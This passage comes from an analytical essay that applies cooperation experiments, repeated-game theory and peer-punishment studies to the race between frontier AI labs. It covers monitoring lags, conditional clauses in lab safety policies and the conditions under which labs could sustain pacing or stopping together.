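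Where the ratio was high enough, cooperators also clustered, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% elsewhere. In theory, even a 5.1% switching rate raises the ratio needed to sustain cooperation from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. All three successful combinations exceeded these higher thresholds.

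The evidence for the exact rule is fairly weak. A higher ratio might encourage cooperation on any network, and when Rand and colleagues controlled for this, the difference in final-round cooperation was only just significant (*p* = 0.047, where 0.05 is the usual limit). They also tested only rings, and had no successful case with more than four neighbours.

### Why the results differ

The rule can be applied to any prisoner's dilemma by calculating an equivalent ratio. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. The ratio is then

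(*T* + *R* − *P* − *S*)/(*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*).

For the Spanish students this is (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or about 5.7.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Equivalent ratio | Ratio high enough? | Did the fixed network help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.7 | No | No |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.7 | No | No difference between networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.7 | Yes | No |
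| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 3.1 on average | 5.7 | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |

The 2.7 is Rand and colleagues' figure. The payoffs in the players' instructions give 3.3, which is still too low for five neighbours.

Payoff ratios therefore explain most of the failures, but not the one in the largest experiment. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment used only one network of each kind. The objection is fair, because the 625 people on the lattice influenced one another and so amount to a single trial. Rand and colleagues also suggest that teenagers may experiment more than adults, but this is a guess.

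It is also odd that a rule derived by assuming that people copy high earners predicts the behaviour of people who seem to ignore earnings. Rand and colleagues offer another reason the rule might work. When *b*/*c* exceeds *k*, one cooperating neighbour repays the whole cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, a cooperator pays 20 points and gets 60 back from one cooperating neighbour. With four neighbours and a ratio of 2, a cooperator pays 40 and gets only 20 back. Someone who is willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose points by it would continue in the first case and stop in the second, without knowing what anyone else earned.

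The Spanish students' behaviour counts against this explanation. In their game, a player facing a defector earned zero whether they cooperated or defected, so no one lost money by cooperating with a defector, yet cooperation still fell to 30%.

Another reason for labs not to copy the highest earner is that a strategy that suits one player may not suit another with different partners. For this reason, *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, a 2025 study, models players who revise their strategies by considering their own payoffs. A lab that relies on subscription revenue might learn little from the success of one that sells advertising.

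### Networks that players can change

When one choice applies to every neighbour, a player can't punish a defector by defecting without also hurting the cooperators nearby. Cutting the link to the defector avoids this problem. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested the effect of letting players change their links, with about 800 volunteers according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). The benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2, and players had 3.25 neighbours on average. Cooperation declined when links were fixed, when they changed at random every round, and when players could change them only occasionally. It stayed high when players could change links often, because they cut links to defectors and formed new ones with cooperators, so defectors lost future partners.

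Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found that sustaining cooperation takes fewer opportunities to change links when players can pick their partners. In an earlier experiment, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis had let players change links only with randomly chosen others, who could not refuse a new link. In Wang, Suri and Watts's experiment, 24 players started with five neighbours each and could cut any of their links or propose a new one to anyone, who could decline. They saw everyone's choices for up to five previous rounds.

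The game lasted 12 rounds. One link change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. A single opportunity halfway through had little effect. Further increases in frequency brought smaller and smaller gains, and Wang and colleagues saw no threshold below which changes were useless.

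Cooperators rarely cut links. Only about 10% of changes to links were cuts, and cooperators accepted roughly 40% of the links that defectors proposed when changes were possible every round. A link to another cooperator earned them 4 points per round, while a link to a defector lost them only 1, so players used their limited changes to add partners. Near the end, when few new partners were left to find, cooperators linked to defectors began to defect instead of cutting those links, and cooperation collapsed.

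Wang and colleagues then raised the loss to a cooperator linked to a defector from 1 to 5, and made two linked defectors lose 1 each instead of gaining 1. Cooperators now did cut links to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. The threat of exclusion is therefore more credible when a player loses more from a link to a defector than they gain from a link to a cooperator.

Very frequent changes to links can also reduce cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* describes a larger experiment, with 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When changes were rare, people kept many links, even to defectors. When changes were very frequent, defectors linked to cooperators faster than the cooperators could drop them, and the cooperators started to defect. Wang and colleagues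 saw no such harm, perhaps because their participants could refuse links.

Moving away from defectors without choosing new partners doesn't seem to be enough to sustain cooperation. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a partly empty grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges grew tired of being cheated. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that when links can change, selfishness still spreads between neighbours but cooperation does not. They suspect that people cooperate to attract new partners, whatever their current ones are doing.

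Access to information can also affect cooperation. *Know Thy Neighbor* found that making players pay to learn about possible partners can hurt cooperation. But information alone may do little to increase it. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six, about as many players as there are frontier labs. Those who saw the results of every game in their group cooperated no more than those who saw only the results of their own games.

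### The links a lab can cut

A lab can choose whom it shares unpublished safety findings with and whose models it helps to test, and it can end a partnership if the other lab gives nothing back. The two sets of payoffs in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest when it would. Sharing safety findings with a lab that never shares any back does a lab little harm, so labs would probably tolerate some free riders. Giving a partner access to an unreleased model is riskier, because a partner that misused it could do serious commercial damage. Labs would have much more reason to end that kind of partnership and to behave well within it.

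A lab can't cut its links of competition or shared danger. If Anthropic stopped working with a careless rival, the rival would still compete for its customers, and an accident at the rival could still harm it. Withholding safety findings could make that accident more likely, a risk that nobody in these experiments faced when they cut a link. The players also had up to 23 possible partners, while a frontier lab has fewer than ten and would struggle to replace one.

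Exclusion was a powerful threat in these games because players earned all their points through their links. But a safety partnership is a small part of what a lab stands to gain. In the early race described above, with a disaster probability of 0.5, a lab earns 75.6 per round by racing past a SAFE rival and 51 by holding back with it. Restraint would be the better choice only if racing lost the lab a partnership worth more than 24.6 per round, which is nearly half of what a restrained lab earns.

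## Restraint that depends on watching rivals

People in these experiments reacted to how their neighbours treated them, and labs can react to their rivals in the same way, with more planning. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

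Most of the network models above cannot represent Hassabis's offer, because their players stick to one move until they copy someone more successful. A few labs that interact repeatedly and look ahead can each make their restraint depend on what the others do. The theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which this is enough to sustain cooperation.

### Retaliation and the last round

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between players who expect to meet again and who return the treatment they get. In its simplest form, grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. In the donation game, with its cost *c* and benefit *b*, let *w* be the probability that another round follows. Two players using grim trigger each earn *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole game. A player who defects gets *b* once and nothing afterwards.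 Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

*w* > *c*/*b*.

If the benefit is five times the cost, another round only has to be more than 20% likely for cooperation to last. In the prisoner's dilemma given at the start, where a lab gets 5 for racing past a restrained rival, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, the figure is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. This condition involves no copying and applies even with only two players. But meeting it only makes lasting cooperation possible. Two players who expect each other to defect will still defect, however many rounds remain.

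Grim trigger is also unforgiving, since a lab that wrongly believed its rival had cheated would end the cooperation for good. Tit for tat, the conditional strategy that Han and colleagues included in the race game, allows cooperation to resume.

Retaliation works less well if the race has a final winner. If the labs know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning removes cooperation all the way back to the first round. Labs avoid this problem as long as they don't know when the race will end. However, a lab that defects may end the race itself by gaining a lead that no rival can overcome. Let *v* be the chance of such a lead multiplied by its value. The required probability of another round then rises from *c*/*b* to

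(*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *v*).

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the requirement rises from 20% to 84% if *v* is 20, and to 96% if *v* is 100.

### Pacing the frontier together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that keep earning money as they develop AI, rather than competing for a single final prize. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Two firms at the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, or advancing together at speed *g*.

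A firm with capability *A* earns profits at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*), where *B* is its rival's capability. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 raises its profits by 22% if its rival does not advance, and by 11% if its rival advances by the same amount.

The restraint two firms can sustain when neither is ahead depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If safety advances at half the speed of racing, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

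| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria for two firms level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

When both firms race, their profits grow faster than when both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5 here. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer the race, and no threat can make them pace forever, because each can secure at least the racing payoff by racing. The firms then face no dilemma, but the race may still be bad for everyone else, since the model counts only the profits that a disaster would destroy. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1.0, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If the hazard is above 1.0, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that always races, because a leader who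 stays at the threshold keeps the whole frontier safe until its rival catches up.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face something like a stag hunt. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate *r* of 3, permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of a firm's initial profits, and permanent racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Each firm would gain 16% if both paced, but neither can get this gain by slowing down alone. In an example with the same racing payoff, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing from the start.

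If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up its lead. The leader waits while the follower races to draw level, and then both advance with the threshold. The leader accepts this only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because the models it has already built would stay dangerous until the threshold caught up with them, and waiting for that would take too long. For the United States and China, this would mean that American labs let Chinese labs catch up before both settled at a safe pace, but American export controls have the opposite effect.

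Grim trigger can also sustain pacing here. Under this strategy, both firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, racing forever is not a credible threat, because a firm would hurt itself by carrying it out.

Patience, greater danger and faster safety progress all make pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. But repeated play can also help firms cooperate in taking risks. When the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than *α*, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

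### How long a breach can stay hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, which is when the rival first sees it. A firm can then race in secret for a period of *L*. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

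With a hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, cheating is worth

(1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first part is what the cheat earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. With no lag, the cheat's total payoff equals the racing payoff of 0.345. It rises to 0.400, the value of pacing, when the lag is about 0.61, and the firms can't sustain pacing if the lag is any longer. At a lag of 0.61, the cheat has a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than in a level race as long as no disaster happens.

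| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.400 | 0.333 or less | Any |

The time unit is arbitrary, so it is more useful to compare 0.61 with the danger than to read it as seven months. At a hazard of 0.9, a race would lead to disaster after 1.1 units on average, so a firm has to discover its rival's breach in a little over half that time. The less dangerous the race, the sooner the firm has to discover the breach. Labs that consider the danger moderate would need to monitor one another's work most closely, although they may also be the least willing to pay for it.

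Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others' later choices. A lab that knows how close its rival is may cut corners on safety, but if it can also see the rival slowing down, it has a reason to slow down too. The most useful information for an agreement is therefore how fast each lab is currently moving, and labs may not need to reveal technical details that would help a rival catch up.

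The model assumes that an AI system creates neither profits nor danger until it is deployed. The attack on Hugging Face shows why this is too simple. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that the company paused some of the work in its research clusters after the incident. If secret development is dangerous, a developer that cheats bears some risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rivals and the public bear the same risk without knowing about it.

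### When a firm can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and that a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing more capable models, not from using existing ones, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the capability at which a firm tied with its rival no longer gains enough profit from further progress to justify the extra risk. At that point a firm can safely stop first, because its rival will see this and want to stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms. Rivalry raises this limit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, the firms stop at a capability of 1.0 if they split the market equally regardless of capability, but they can go as far as 3.5 if the more capable firm gets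 a larger share.

A delay now hides a rival's restraint instead of its cheating. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and a disaster can still happen in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, continued racing leads to disaster after one time unit on average, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The threshold is this high because a joint stop in the example is worth 8.5 times as much as a race.

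The firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. With an average delay of two units in the same example, every equilibrium leads to disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival will otherwise hold out. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever. These percentages are low because a joint stop is so valuable in the example.

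Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make it harder for labs to stop together. If the labs put the chance at 8%, they can agree to stop on the same date when the average delay in getting this news is longer than about 2.3 units. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each lab prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6. A moderately fast inspection system could therefore break up an agreement to stop together, unless it also made labs willing to stop before their rivals.

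The value of stopping depends on whether it removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a background risk that remains after every firm has stopped. In that case, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than to its current level. A higher background risk prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

Both models leave out important differences between developers. The two firms are equal apart from any head start, and they agree on the hazard. If one lab believed the hazard was 0.4 and the other 0.9 in the pacing example, the first would prefer to race and the second could not hold it to an agreement. The models also assume that safety advances at a speed neither firm can change. But labs do much of the safety research themselves, so a lab that moved computing power from capability research to safety might raise the threshold for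 everyone, while one that fell far behind might contribute less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason not to pause alone, arguing that responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research".

### How people respond to a rival's last move

When both racing and pacing are equilibria, theory alone can't predict which one players will choose. Fernández Domingos and Han provide some evidence from the repeated race described earlier, in which 338 people recruited online played as competing companies. A SAFE move advanced a player by one step and an UNSAFE move by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which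 they had played UNSAFE.

The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two preregistered hypotheses. They found no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and a separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain part of this result, because a single UNSAFE move added little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays SAFE, one UNSAFE move wins the whole prize and carries a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. It yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing SAFE throughout. The opponent can catch up by playing one UNSAFE move in response, so players had good reason to watch each other closely.

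Fernández Domingos and Han found the link with the opponent's last move, like their other positive findings, in exploratory analyses they ran after their hypotheses had failed. When two players were level and one had just played SAFE, that player's odds of choosing UNSAFE next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE. People who chose UNSAFE in the first round also tended to choose it later.

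The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. After both players chose SAFE in a round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a quarter in one full analysis (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE against a SAFE opponent, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing UNSAFE again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that every choice depends on the whole history of a race, so these patterns don't prove that one player's UNSAFE move caused the other's.

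When language models replace human subjects in such games, a simulated lab can make plausible moves without understanding the game. Before interpreting one model's choices, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested whether it understood this race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

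### When several players must watch one another

With two players, the victim of a breach is also the one who punishes it. In a larger group, some players may learn of a breach late or not at all. In the public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each, a player who withholds its tokens saves 12 points a round, and each other player's contribution is worth 8 points to it. Suppose players can't see the total in the pool, and anyone who sees another player withhold stops contributing for good. If player *j* stops *d* rounds after the breach, contributing remains worthwhile when the sum of *w*^*d* over the other three players is at least 12/8, or 1.5.

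| How the others learn of a breach | Required chance of another round |
|---|---|
| All three see it at once and stop in the next round | 50% |
| A hub sees it, and the other two see the hub stop | 65% |
| News passes along a line from one player to the next | 69% |
| All three see it late and stop after six rounds | 89% |
| Nobody sees it | No chance is high enough |

A hidden internal model has the same effect as the six-round delay, because the other labs learn of the breach late even if every lab observes every other.

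The players who see a breach must also want to act on it. In the line, the player next to the cheat gets 24 points a round if it keeps contributing. If it stops, it gets 36 points in the first round, 28 in the second and 20 in each round after that, as the others stop in turn. When another round is more than about 82% likely, it gets more by continuing to contribute, which leaves the others unaware of the breach. A lab that caught a rival cheating could have the same reason to keep quiet if exposing the breach would lead all the other labs to race.

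Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies a similar problem, with players who keep meeting new partners. Anyone who meets a defector starts to defect, so one defection spreads through the community and eventually hurts the player who began it. This threat can sustain cooperation if players are patient and lose enough by cooperating with a defector that they prefer to join in the punishment. Alexander Wolitzky's *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (2013) considers players who see only some of the others, and finds that more central players cooperate more. Likewise, in the table, a hub whose moves everyone can see needs only a 50% chance of another round to cooperate, while the players around it need 65%.

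Players can also tell one another about a breach. Nageeb Ali and David Miller show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016) that a victim may prefer to cheat its other partners instead of reporting honestly. If the group shuns cheaters forever, this temptation is so strong that no pair can cooperate more than it could if the two partners relied only on threats against each other. The group can sustain more cooperation if it eventually lets cheaters back in. An agreement among labs to share news of breaches might therefore work better if exclusion is temporary.

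Labs can't fully rely even on one another's published promises. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. One developer had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It replaced that promise with a weaker clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and didn't mention this in its list of changes or its announcement. The developer also lengthened the interval between reviews from six months to twelve, but listed this only as an adjustment. A rival would have to compare the documents to find out what had changed.

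### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some labs have written conditional restraint into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits it not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a further condition, that OpenAI avoid "a race to the bottom on safety" by keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and sharing information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism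 when OpenAI published it.

The clause resembles a trigger strategy, since OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may relax them if a rival doesn't match them. It is a weak deterrent because OpenAI says only that it may respond, and the conditions it sets keep the response mild. The clause also applies only when a rival releases a model, so a rival that built a dangerous model and used it only internally would not trigger it. The clause is better suited to limiting what OpenAI loses to a less careful competitor.

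The condition about staying more protective limits how far safeguards can weaken. If three labs with this clause have safeguards of 10 on a ten-point scale and a fourth lab has 4, the three could drop to just above 4. The least careful lab would effectively set the standard for the other three, but the clause alone would not take them below its level.

This protection fails if labs misjudge one another. Suppose two labs start with safeguards at 10. Each rates the other's safeguards two points too low and lets its own fall to one point above that rating. The first lab rates the second at 8 and moves to 9. The second then rates the first at 7 and moves to 8, so the first rates the second at 6 and moves to 7. Both keep falling while each believes it is the more careful. Labs are prone to this mistake if Tan is right that their leaders tend to think themselves safer than their rivals. OpenAI's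 promise to confirm the facts rigorously would help only if its rivals let it see enough to do so.

Whether a release meets the requirement not to increase overall risk also depends on the kind of danger. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second model with similar safeguards may add little risk, because people with bad intentions can already use the first. But when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a second lab's model adds a new chance of disaster, which the rival's carelessness does not justify.

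Anthropic makes its restraint conditional in the opposite direction. Besides its basic plans, its policy contains commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its stricter recommendations for the industry. This part of the policy doesn't let Anthropic lower the basic plans because of what a rival does. But if every lab adopted the same rule, each would wait for the others and none would take the stricter steps first, which is the waiting problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Anthropic says it will also promote its recommendations by setting an example, which could end the waiting if it carried out some of them before its rivals did.

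A lab that adopts a conditional policy can also weaken other labs' promises by revealing that it won't hold back unconditionally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi discusses Anthropic's move away from unilateral commitments and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" If the most safety-minded lab describes unconditional restraint as too great a sacrifice, a rival may conclude that no lab will hold back for long. In a stag hunt, that belief alone can be enough to make the rival race.

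OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident without making the pause conditional on what other labs did. It stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader slows down alone when it believes the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and the incident may have raised OpenAI's estimate of the hazard. But the pause was short, and OpenAI may also have needed the time to secure its own systems, so the pause is weak evidence that a lab would give up its lead for the sake of others.

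## Punishment by rivals

When a lab responds to a careless rival by racing too, it also hurts the labs that held back. Peer punishment is more precise, because a player gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the payoff of one particular player. Researchers usually study it by adding a second stage to the public goods game. In that stage, players see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to take tokens from others.

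### The effect of four tokens

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) uses a version in which each token spent on punishment removes three from its target. In the first stage, which is the four-player game described earlier, a player who withholds 20 tokens while the others contribute everything gains 12. Four tokens spent on punishment cancel that gain, and a fifth makes withholding worse than contributing.

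Punishment benefits the group only if people contribute more afterwards, or if the threat alone keeps them contributing. Otherwise, it adds to the group's losses. The withheld contribution costs the group 12 tokens, and five tokens of punishment destroy another 20, counting what the punishers spend and what the target loses.

In theory, selfish players would ignore the threat of punishment. Punishing in the last round costs tokens and earns nothing, so nobody would do it. By the same backward reasoning that undermines retaliation, nobody would punish or contribute in earlier rounds either. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this with 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, but ten points given to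 the same player cost 30.

| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members every round | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In one of the fixed groups, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. People also punished when they could not benefit later, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. In two further sessions where no one ever met the same person twice, contributions did not differ significantly from those in the other changing groups.

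In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups were ahead with punishment by the fourth round, but changing groups took nine rounds. By the end, the gains were about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing groups. If a round corresponds to one generation of AI models, a race might end before the benefits outweighed the early losses.

### Punishing the people who contribute

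Herrmann and colleagues ran their version with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that people often punished players who had contributed at least as much as they had. They call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, but in others people punished generous players as harshly as free riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
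| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment, since people who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to punish contributors in the next round, but this link was strong in only seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some people also resent those who make them look bad, or want to earn more than everyone else. The last motive also applies to a lab that cares mostly about staying ahead of its rivals.

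Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works better alongside strong legal institutions than as a replacement for them. This is discouraging for relations between states, which have no common police force or court as powerful as those within a country.

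Players can also use punishment to enforce a bad standard. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing did not benefit the group. In one version, average contributions still rose from 0.7 to 3.4 units a round once players could punish one another. If most labs regarded rapid release as normal, they might similarly pressure a lab that waited.

### Retaliation

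The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew how much they had been punished but not by whom. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage in which players learned who had punished them and could punish back. In groups whose members changed every round, players retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments, and more than half the time they used exactly as many points as they had received. Contributions fell to 3.1 tokens by the last round, compared with 9.3 in a control session without retaliation. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), reports that cooperators became less willing to punish and that groups earned less than with no punishment.

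A longer game might give people time to settle their disputes. Simon Gächter and colleagues found in 2008 that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds, but their players couldn't take revenge on a particular person. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared three treatments over 30 rounds, with ten groups of four in each. One had no punishment, and another had a single anonymous chance to punish per round. In the third, players kept the same identification numbers throughout, saw who had punished whom, and could continue punishing until everyone stopped or ran out of money.

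| Treatment | Average contribution | Average earnings per round, rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 22.7 |
| Anonymous punishment | 13.5 | 27.7 |
| Open punishment with revenge | 12.6 | 24.3 |

People contributed about as much when revenge was possible, but some groups lost the gains to feuds. Earnings in this treatment were not significantly higher than with no punishment, even in the second half. The difference in earnings between the two punishment treatments was not significant either, so there were too few groups to tell whether revenge lowered earnings. Frontier labs are closer to the treatment that allowed revenge, because they know one another and a lab can usually tell which rival has criticised it or cut it off.

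Andrighetto and colleagues found that players contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Labs may therefore gain more from explaining a complaint privately before acting on it than from making their sanctions harsher.

### When there are only two players

Punishment is less useful when two players meet repeatedly, because each can already respond to a defection by defecting. In *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), 104 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round. Some could also punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the other player. With punishment available, cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of moves when cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, and from 43% to 60% when it gave three times as much. But average earnings did not change significantly, and people who punished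 more earned less. In the game with the twofold benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished.

High earners usually responded to defection with defection, while low earners punished. If the other player defected again, defecting left both with 0, but punishing left the punisher with −2 and the defector with −3. Punishing also used up the player's move for that round, whereas players in the public goods game could contribute and punish in the same round. The result is therefore more relevant to two rival states than to five labs, where a lab that stops cooperating hurts all the others.

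A stronger player doesn't necessarily do better by punishing. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones and found that defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment did not make this more likely, and in some circumstances it made the punished player more likely to defect and retaliate.

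### Leaving the cost to others

Punishment that makes a free rider contribute again benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't pay for it. Suppose one player spends 5 tokens to punish someone who withheld 20, and the target contributes fully from then on. The other three players each gain 8 tokens a round. The punisher recovers its 5 tokens in the next round, but the two who didn't punish gain just as much without spending anything. Contributing while leaving the cost of punishment to others is called second-order free riding.

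With these numbers, a player should still punish if it expects nobody else to, as in the snowdrift game. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) argues that much of the experimental evidence comes from situations like this, in which punishers can expect to gain overall. If labs behaved the same way, the lab with the most to lose from a rival's carelessness might act alone. But the labs could also all wait, each hoping another would act.

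People seem to free ride on punishment less than this reasoning suggests. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports that people inclined to free ride punished low contributors about as much as did people who contribute when others do. Those inclined to free ride also contributed more when they faced punishment. These findings may not apply to companies, whose managers have to justify the cost of a sanction to investors.

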